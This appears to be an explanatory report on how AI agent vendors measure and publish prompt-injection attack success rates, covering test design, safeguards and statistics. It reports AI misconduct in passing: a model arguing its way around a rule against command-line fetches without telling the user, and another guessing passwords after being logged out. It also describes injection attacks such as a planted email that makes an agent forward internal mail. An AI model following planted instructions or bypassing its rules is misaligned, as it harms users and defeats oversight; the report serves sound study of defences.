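# How AI agent vendors report failures and safety behaviour under adversarial inputs

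## AI agents, hostile inputs and the documents vendors publish

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as answer questions. For example, it can book a flight by opening the airline's website, filling in the form and paying. A vendor is a company that sells or offers an agent, whether or not it trained the underlying model. Vendors publish some figures on how often hostile content can hijack their agents, how often the agents break their own rules, and how well they do ordinary work. These figures come from very different tests, and a reader who doesn't know what the vendor tested can easily mistake one kind of figure for another.

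There is no settled definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses working criteria instead. To qualify, a product had to be able to do most of a task without continuous user input, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, and handle tasks that the user had only partly specified. It also needed write access to a computer. Twelve of the 30 are chat applications with tools attached, five work mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for routine work. Some agents in the last group start without anyone typing a request, for example when a new email arrives or a database record changes.

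An agent's surface is the setting in which it works and in which someone can attack it, such as a browser, a coding terminal, a desktop or a connected mailbox.

### How an email takes over an agent

Ordinary software keeps its code separate from the data it handles. A mail program, for example, displays the sentences in an email but does not carry them out. A language model lacks this separation. It receives the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of its tools all as text, and any of that text can work as an instruction. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI search company Perplexity, lists the separation of code and data among the core assumptions that agents change.

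Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

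A prompt injection is an instruction planted by an attacker that the agent follows as if its user had given it. An injection is indirect when it sits in content the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or an email. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the term "agent hijacking" for the same thing. In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

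Chatbots are also vulnerable to injection, but the damage is mostly limited to the text they display. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent run code or leak data. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, and most useful agents can do both.

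Vendors respond by training the model to ignore planted instructions and by adding safeguards around it. Anthropic, for instance, runs probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and in some products adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

### Hijacking, misuse and ordinary rule-breaking

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks of Operator, an early browser agent, by whether the website, the user or the model is "misaligned". This scheme still works well for interpreting vendors' figures.

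A hostile website or email leads to hijacking, as in the inbox example, where the user did nothing wrong.

In misuse, the harmful request comes from the user, who might ask the agent to help with a fraud or, in one of OpenAI's examples, to order regulated chemicals to a home address. The agent should refuse. But an agent that refused everything would score perfectly on misuse, so a fair test must also count false blocks, which are legitimate requests that the model refuses or a safeguard stops. Anthropic tests its coding agent, Claude Code, on 61 requests that violate its usage policy and 61 sensitive requests that the policy permits.

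The remaining failures involve no attacker and no bad intent. When OpenAI ran Operator without its protections on 100 everyday tasks, the agent's mistakes included an email sent to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Sometimes the agent commits a violation, which is any action or output that breaks a rule set by the vendor, the user or the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a violation from the company's internal use. The model had instructions not to fetch web addresses through the command line, but it did so when the permitted tool could not reach a page. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the rule and then argued a way around it. It did not tell the user.

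A buyer can infer little from a good result on one of these failures about how an agent will handle the others. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect injections. But in tests without the production safeguards, the same underlying model refused about 86% of harmful computer-use tasks, while the older Opus 5 refused about 94%. The protections also differ. For a later version of Operator, OpenAI listed a monitor that pauses the agent when the screen looks suspicious, which helps against injection but doesn't stop the agent from emailing the wrong person. OpenAI listed asking the user to confirm before a final action as a protection against both problems.

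The US government divides the subject a little differently. In January 2026 it asked for comments on the security of agents, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists adversarial attacks on models, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. It has no separate category for malicious users. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes the last group as risks that arise "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". *RFC AI Agent Security*, a reply from Princeton researchers, addresses that neglected group and reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes, so one run without a failure is weak evidence of how an agent will behave next time.

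### What the vendor tested and what the buyer gets

A vendor can test the bare model, the model with safeguards around it, or the finished product with its permission settings, confirmation prompts and standing instructions. The results can differ greatly. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attack attempts on each. Against an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, 29.7% of attempts succeeded with no safeguards and none succeeded with "auto mode", the company's strongest set of safeguards.

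Neither figure applies to every customer. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, where the probes on incoming content are always on. It did not test Cowork with the probes on and auto mode off, because it wanted to compare the model without safeguards to its safest configuration. The result for a Cowork user who has auto mode off therefore lies between the two published figures, but Anthropic did not measure it in this test.

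Buyers get different products depending on how they buy. A subscriber to a vendor's own app gets the finished product, including features that may not be available elsewhere. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes one, a Lockdown Mode that limits or disables risky functions such as web browsing. A company that rents a model through a programming interface (API) to build its own agent has to build many of these features itself. It may also get a different model. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its o3 model in May of that year, it kept the API version on the older GPT-4o.

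The position is less clear for businesses that use an agent-building platform. Staufer and colleagues found that vendors of these platforms generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protection. Their example is HubSpot's Breeze. OpenAI trains the underlying model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer sets up the agent and decides which actions need approval. Customers cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee everything they will use the platform for.

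Anthropic also sells one model under two names. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while direct access to Mythos is for vetted customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology.

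Anthropic tested different configurations in different contexts and noted its choices throughout the 5.1 card. The misuse tests ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. The outside injection benchmark ran with the standard blocking classifiers on and the injection-specific protections off.

### Where the results appear

Results are scattered over several kinds of document, and they differ in purpose as well as in author.

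| Document | Who writes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Reports the developer's tests of a model or agent at release |
| Safety framework report | The developer | Judges the risk from the developer's models against limits it set for itself |
| Security blog post | The vendor, or outside researchers | Explains an attack, a defence or a way of testing |
| Vulnerability notice | The vendor or the finder of the flaw | Identifies one flaw, so that users can protect themselves |
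| Incident report | The vendor, an affected party or the press | Describes something that went wrong, in use or in testing |
| Compliance certificate | An outside auditor | Confirms that a company meets a security or privacy standard |

Most of the numbers are in system cards, many of which describe a model rather than a finished agent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models that customers may use for many purposes, whereas the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers one product, including its browser, terminal and connections to outside accounts. Cards for finished agents are rare; Staufer and colleagues found them for four of the 30 agents they studied.

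Framework reports are broader than system cards. Anthropic's Risk Reports, for example, cover all of its models at the time of publication and appear on a separate schedule from the system cards. Each card explains what the new model changes in the latest Risk Report, so a card alone contains only part of the company's argument.

Blog posts are less regular. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed GPT-Red, an in-house model that attacks other models and revises its attempts based on their responses. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as calling its earlier models "highly vulnerable" to these attacks. The admission is candid and useful, but vendors can choose whether to publish such posts.

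Each vulnerability notice covers a single flaw. The notice for EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in a public catalogue of software flaws, concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's data. A specially written email could expose sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. The notice establishes that the flaw existed, but a buyer cannot work out a failure rate from it.

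Compliance certificates are the easiest vendor documents to misread. Standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 concern how a company controls and protects information, so a company can hold valid certificates even if its agent would forward a user's emails to a stranger. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security, with little testing of the agents themselves. HubSpot lists certifications for Breeze and reports a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in, but has not published the method or the results.

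### The vendor as examiner

Most of this evidence is limited because the vendor chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish. Anthropic states in both of its cards that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. OpenAI built Operator's injection test from 31 scenarios that older versions of the model had at some point been vulnerable to. Such a test is a sensible way to check whether a fix worked, but it doesn't reliably show how the model would handle attacks nobody has tried yet.

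Vendors also decide when to publish results. OpenAI dated the GPT-5.6 card 9 July 2026 and later added prompt-injection results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covered the addition on 5 August.

If a vendor doesn't say beforehand what score would count as failing, it can always conclude that a higher score still falls short of the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reviews Anthropic's November card and asks what results on its cybersecurity tests would have changed the company's mind, though the post accepts several of Anthropic's conclusions.

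Vendors do disclose some awkward findings. Anthropic reported that an early version of Opus 5 guessed passwords after someone accidentally logged it out of a service. It also had another of its models compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. The review found that the draft understated measurements of Opus 5 making confident claims and later retracting them, and Anthropic revised the text. This was a real check, though Anthropic controlled the reviewer, the records and the final edit.

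Three outside evaluators, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Outside testing helps, but the results can be misleading. According to Help Net Security, both 5.2 versions said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

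## How an attack success rate is calculated

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. To measure it, testers build scenarios and run the agent through them. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), each scenario pairs an ordinary user task with an injection. Each run through a scenario counts as one attempt. Testers make many attempts, then divide the number of successful attempts by the total.

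Each of these steps involves choices, which published figures often omit. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request from its own user. It found that definitions of the success rate were frequently ambiguous, and that researchers often left the calculation out of the code they released.

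### What counts as a success

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is with a program. In Anthropic's browser test for Claude Opus 5, a checker inside the test environment verifies whether the injection worked. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a strict version of this check. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate in a health app. If the agent opens the health app and enters the right blood pressure but the wrong heart rate, it scores 0.82 out of 1. The attack counts as a failure because the pass mark is 0.99.

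The DeepMind team chose a harmless goal for the attacker in that scenario to test whether a model obeys text that arrives from a tool, separately from whether it recognises a dangerous action. A test built around stolen emails mixes the two, so its attack success rate measures something slightly different.

A program is not as good at judging whether the user would notice the attack, so the competition behind CAISI's finding that all 13 models were vulnerable used two judges for most scenarios. A program checked for the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The organisers based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

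The second judge lowers the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, but only about 24% of its harmful actions passed the second judge, so it carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

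People can also judge whether an attack succeeded. For *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a reviewer read the transcripts of all 1,200 runs and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed all of it. In one task, the agent had to add a backdoor to some code, commit the change and push it to the shared repository. An agent that wrote the backdoor and stopped there counted as having resisted.

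Any judge makes mistakes, and the mistakes don't simply cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result:

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The judge's hit rate is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In one example, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's hit rate and false alarm rate differ between the two systems.

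False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of attacks succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of them but also counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. The measured rate would be about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes would be false alarms.

Even if every attack is judged correctly, an average success rate can mix trivial harms with serious ones. CAISI tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing files and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied widely between tasks. The average doesn't show that running a malicious script was among both the more successful and the more damaging attacks.

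### What the successes are divided by

Dividing the same successes by different totals can produce very different rates. In the competition, participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. They publish the rate per attempt, which counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

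Some testers leave out attacks that the agent never saw. In a post about its browser extension, Anthropic reports a rate of 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, calculated as a share of the attacks the model encountered. An attempt is not counted if the agent finishes its task without opening the page that contains the injection. That makes sense for a test of the model's resistance, but it leaves out cases where the user was safe because the agent never reached the page.

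How often an agent reaches the planted text depends on the task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes a test of 20 scenarios with the injection placed one to five steps into the agent's work. Over the first three steps, each extra step cut the odds of success to roughly a third. An injection at the third step succeeded in only one scenario, where the ordinary task needed three tools and so took the agent that far in its normal work. A tester who excluded attacks the agent never reached would report a higher success rate than one who counted them all.

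### Attempts, scenarios and the attack budget

The attack budget, written k, is the number of attempts an attacker is allowed per scenario. For a test with N scenarios and k attempts at each, there are two common rates:

attempt-level rate = successful attempts ÷ (N × k)

scenario-level rate = scenarios with at least one successful attempt ÷ N

The scenario-level and attempt-level rates are identical when each scenario gets one attempt. With more attempts per scenario, the scenario-level rate can only stay the same or rise, because a scenario stays in the count once an attack on it has succeeded. The attempt-level rate can also fall.

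The chance of success within k attempts on a single scenario follows from the chance that every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 1%, for example, ten attempts give the attacker a chance of about 10%, and 200 attempts give about 87%.

Real scenarios differ in difficulty, so each has its own p. Predicting the scenario-level rate therefore requires calculating the chance for each scenario separately and then averaging the results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that attacks succeed on easy scenarios after few attempts but need many more on a few very hard ones, so the overall rate rises much more slowly than the formula predicts for any single scenario.

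In two tests, more attempts raised the attack success rate, though not to 100%. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. In the DeepMind test, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full 320. Kurakin and colleagues report these results as the share of scenarios in which the model resisted attack, 87% and 66%.

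Attack success rates are not comparable when they allow the attacker different numbers of attempts. Anthropic reports a benchmark on which an attacker has a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance is 3.1% on a single attempt and 20.0% within 15. Comparing the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 with the single-attempt rate for Sol would make the two models look much more similar than they are at 15 attempts each.

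Researchers also make the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method, with 392 attempts per request, and 31% for an older one, with a single attempt. Over 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova's team then sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with its output set to be unusually random. For 83% of the requests, the model complied at least once.

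Also, a test can directly estimate the success rate only up to the number of attempts it sampled. Beyond that, the rate must be extrapolated, a point that *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) makes about repeated attempts in general. If attacks on a scenario work 1% of the time, a test of ten attempts will show no success in about nine runs out of ten, the same result as for a scenario that is impossible to break.

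### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses the same fixed list of known attacks for every model. It is repeatable and takes few resources to run. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attacks after seeing the agent's responses.

CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model had not changed, so the 11% figure mainly showed that the old attacks no longer worked.

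By mid-2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues, static attacks no longer succeeded against the newest models. Adaptive attackers have also beaten many published defences.

"Adaptive" covers a wide range of procedures, however. Anthropic tests its models with Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan. In the desktop test, Shade optimises its attacks directly against the test scenarios. In the coding test, Shade first optimises its attacks against earlier models, and Anthropic then uses them on the new model. The coding test is therefore partly static, because Shade developed the attacks against models other than the one being tested.

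The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's ability. Kurakin and colleagues kept the scenarios and the budget of 150 attempts fixed and changed only the AI model that wrote the attacks. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when three weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, but in only 87% of scenarios when Argon wrote them itself. A rate from an adaptive test therefore goes out of date as attackers get better models.

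### Safeguards and reasoning

In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5 and cut the number of scenarios in which an attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded from 81 to one. The DeepMind team switched off the protections outside the Gemini models because it wanted to study the models themselves.

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which vendors often call thinking. For Opus 4.8 without safeguards, reasoning reduced the attempt-level rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but increased the rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. The increase is surprising because reasoning gives the model a chance to notice that an instruction is suspicious. Anthropic does not explain it in the card.

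A buyer needs the attack success rate for the setting they will use. Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for ten of their 13 models, to be fair to models that lack it, and left it on for the other three. Their ranking may not hold for customers who run those ten models with reasoning on.

### The browser figures worked through

Anthropic's browser test has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, or 1,290 attempts per model. The table shows the results with reasoning on and safeguards off. The third column applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ to the attempt-level rate, as if every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success.

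| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 98% | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 31% | 11 of 129 (8.5%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9% | 9 of 129 (7.0%) |

For Opus 4.8, the chance that a single attempt fails is 0.685. If every attempt independently had that chance of failing, all ten would fail in about 2% of scenarios (0.685¹⁰), and at least one would succeed in the other 98%. In fact, all ten failed in 48 of the 129 scenarios. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 40 scenarios with at least one success, but there were only 11.

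Attacks must therefore succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and rarely or never in others. This could happen because some scenarios are easier to attack, or because an attacker who finds a method that works in one scenario keeps using it there. The published totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Opus 4.8 had about 406 successful attacks in 81 scenarios, an average of five out of ten attempts in each of those scenarios. Opus 5 had about 48 in 11 scenarios, an average of a little over four out of ten. The newer model improved mostly by resisting every attempt in many more scenarios, but in those where at least one attack succeeded, attempts worked almost as often as they had against Opus 4.8.

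The comparison with Sonnet 5 shows why both rates are necessary. Attacks succeeded at least once in a similar number of scenarios, 11 for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5, but the success rate per attempt was four times as high for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had only about 12 successful attacks across its nine scenarios, so in most of them just one of the ten attempts succeeded. An attacker who found a weak spot in Opus 5 could expect to use it again fairly reliably, but one who found a weak spot in Sonnet 5 would usually need several tries.

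The competition results show the same pattern on a larger scale. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but Dziemian and colleagues report that these successes covered 13 of its 37 scenarios, or 35%, so a vendor could truthfully report either figure as the attack success rate.

### Sampling error and the meaning of zero

With auto mode on, no attack against Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. The true attack success rate could still be above zero, because a small weakness can easily go undetected in a test of this size.

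Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, deal with the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a side effect. Their method is to find the highest true rate that could still plausibly produce no events. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

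upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds in a test of 129 scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is 2.3%. If attacks would succeed within ten attempts in 2.3% of all scenarios of this kind, a test of 129 would still record no successes about one time in 20.

The 1,290 attempts can't be used as n to bring the limit down to 0.23%, because that calculation requires independent attempts. In the results without safeguards, attempts on the same scenario were far from independent, so ten failures in one scenario contain much less information than one failure in each of ten scenarios.

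The usual error bar extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the result, where p is the measured success rate and n is the number of cases. When p is zero, the error bar has zero width and doesn't show the uncertainty in the result. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also found in simulations that such error bars are generally too narrow for small tests. They recommend a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that works near zero. *Learning to Inject* (2026) follows this practice, reporting one attack's success rate as 0.00% with an interval from 0 to 2.60%, based on 144 cases.

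The small number of scenarios also explains an odd result in Anthropic's coding test, which has 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 8 scenarios without the probes that screen incoming content, and in 11 with them. The Wilson intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 10% to 35% without probes and 16% to 43% with them, so the result is weak evidence that the probes made the model easier to break. The attempt-level rate fell slightly with probes, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

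Many of these scenarios may also be borderline. If an attack has a 1 in 200 chance of working, 200 attempts will produce at least one success in about 63% of runs, so the attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next without any change to the agent. The Mythos 5 figures are not evidence that the probes do harm, but they also provide little evidence that the probes helped this model.

Attempt-level rates need wider error bars than the ordinary standard error gives, again because attempts are clustered by scenario. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a standard error that accounts for related questions, which on one reading test was three times the ordinary one. For Opus 5's browser result of 3.70%, the ordinary standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. Miller's version would be about 1.1 points even if the 48 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the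 11 scenarios where any attack succeeded. The 95% confidence interval would then be roughly 1.6% to 5.8%, or wider if the successes were less evenly spread.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is still clear, because the Wilson intervals for their scenario-level rates do not overlap. The interval is about 54% to 71% for Opus 4.8 and about 5% to 15% for Opus 5. When two models have closer rates, Miller recommends comparing them scenario by scenario, because models often do poorly on the same items. Outside readers cannot do this with Anthropic's table, which gives only totals.

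### From a test rate to real use

An error bar describes uncertainty about scenarios like those in the test. Miller explicitly treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. Anthropic curated its 129 browser scenarios rather than picking them at random from the web, filled them with high-quality attacks and made sure that the agent would always see the attack. The 2.3% limit therefore applies to a hypothetical collection of similar scenarios, and not directly to ordinary browsing.

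The desktop test is smaller still, with 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of them, or 7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 31%. A test this size can reveal a large improvement, but it can't cover the variety of programs and documents on a real desktop.

Attacks developed against older models tend to understate a new model's attack success rate, because the developer may have since fixed the weaknesses they exploit. Error bars don't include this bias. Dziemian and colleagues showed how much the source of the attacks can matter by re-running successful attacks from the competition on other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5, while attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Anthropic notes a related problem in its own benchmark comparison,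 where Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is not directly comparable with the rest because participants had developed some of the attacks against it.

Other features of these tests push the rate above what users should expect. Participants in the competition could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try.

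Most content that an agent reads contains no attack, so the risk per page is the chance that the page contains an injection multiplied by the chance that the injection works. If one page in 10,000 contained an injection as good as those in the browser test, a success rate of 3.70% would mean about one hijacking per 270,000 pages. The one in 10,000 figure is invented for illustration, and the real figure can't be worked out from the success rate alone.

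The argument about detection is weaker for attacks on many people at once. Someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes makes a thousand attempts, but each victim sees only one. The attempt-level rate is more useful for assessing this kind of attack, and even a low rate may be enough for the attacker. Anthropic calls a 1% success rate a "meaningful risk" in its post on the browser extension. The scenario-level rate better reflects the risk to a company facing a determined attacker who can keep trying, provided the test allows about as many attempts as the attacker could make.

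## Anthropic's published attack tests

Anthropic publishes a longer and more detailed series of attack success rates than any other agent vendor. After Claude Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that Anthropic's system card included injection tests for four surfaces, while none of the others covered more than one. Because Anthropic repeats the same kinds of test from card to card, outsiders can compare the figures across cards. Many of the apparent improvements and setbacks come at least partly from changes in the tests.

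### How the tests work

Two of the tests use Gray Swan's Shade, which combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from human attackers. The coding test has 40 scenarios. The desktop test, in which the agent uses a graphical interface as a person would, has 14. Both tests allow 200 attempts at each scenario. Gray Swan trains the coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios, against earlier Claude models.

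Anthropic built the browser test itself. The version in its July card for Opus 5 has 129 environments, with ten attempts at each. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the attacks. The agent encounters these attacks in screenshots or page text.

The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark is the only one of the four tests that also covers other companies' models. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. In July it contained 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks came from competitions and were selected because they worked against several of the models participants targeted. Their goals are irreversible harms, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Testers run the stored attacks against each model and estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or 15 attempts. Because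 the attacks are fixed, the test is static, and Anthropic warns in the same card that static tests can give a false sense of security.

Earlier cards also included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked Anthropic's latest model. When the Opus 5 card appeared, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for that model and promised to add the results later. Its September card for Fable 5.1 has no bounty results either. These results matter because bounty participants develop their attacks on the new model, while Shade's coding attacks and the benchmark's stored attacks were all developed on other models.

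### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

The series begins in November 2025 with a test of Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's browser extension, which ran with new safeguards. Anthropic's attacker had 100 attempts per environment and could combine techniques already known to work. Of the attacks the model encountered, 1.4% succeeded. The later browser test differed on all of these conditions, so the 1.4% isn't a valid baseline for it.

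Opus 4.5 looked much weaker on the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, an older test from Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* puts the chance of a strong attack succeeding at 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100.

The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reported very different results for coding and desktop use, so the coding result alone could mislead a buyer. According to VentureBeat, no coding attack succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. On the desktop, with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If the desktop test had 14 scenarios at the time, the last two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios.

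Opus 4.8 followed in May, with mixed results. Opus 5, released in July, was far more robust on every surface. With reasoning on and no safeguards, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% on the desktop, and from 31.5% to 3.70% in the browser. These figures are the most trustworthy comparison in the series because they all come from the July card, which reports results from the same tests for both models.

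The probes that screen incoming content reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by about 70% in the coding test, to 2.09% of attempts, but by less than 30% in the desktop test, to 5.11%. Anthropic doesn't say why the probes work less well on the desktop.

The figures for a protected browser are harder to compare over time. In May, Anthropic reported that 0.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with safeguards. In July, it reported 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts, but this figure applies to auto mode, while the May figure was for a different set of safeguards. The drop therefore shows that the protection improved, but not that the model did.

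### The coding setback in Opus 4.8

No coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6, but 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. With reasoning off, at least one attack succeeded in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The July table has no row for Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show whether the model got worse or the attacker got better.

Opus 4.8 had a weakness in coding that its closest successors lacked. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 all faced the same attacker in July, and fewer than 0.6% of attempts succeeded against each of them.

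Opus 4.6 may have had it too. Shade learns from earlier models, which could have included Opus 4.6 by the time Gray Swan tested Opus 4.8. An attacker trained that way might well succeed against Opus 4.6 today. The desktop results also count against a general decline in robustness, since attacks succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios for Opus 4.8, fewer than the apparent 11 for Opus 4.6.

These figures can change greatly with the attacker alone. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported in September that, on the same 40 scenarios, the share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% with the old attacker to 90.93% with the new one. February's zero is therefore poor evidence that Opus 4.6 was safe. Finding out would require testing Opus 4.6 against the newer attacker.

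### Why Anthropic retired the older benchmark

Anthropic announced in its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5 that it would stop reporting ART. It explained in July that its models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases, so the benchmark could barely distinguish one from the next. The results for Mythos Preview, released in the spring, support this. hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarises that model's card, gives an attack success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt across ART's 19 scenarios and near zero at 100 attempts. Opus 4.5's rate had been 63% months earlier.

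The replacement, the IPI benchmark, has more varied and realistic scenarios, includes desktop tasks, and can distinguish between models after fewer attempts. These advantages justify adding the new test more than they justify dropping ART. A benchmark on which a vendor is already near the best possible score can still reveal a decline, and the coding results show that a new Claude model may be weaker than expected. ART was also the only external measure that appeared throughout the earlier cards. If Anthropic had kept reporting it, even as a single line in an appendix, readers could have followed the same test from Opus 4.5 onwards.

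### The scores for other companies' models

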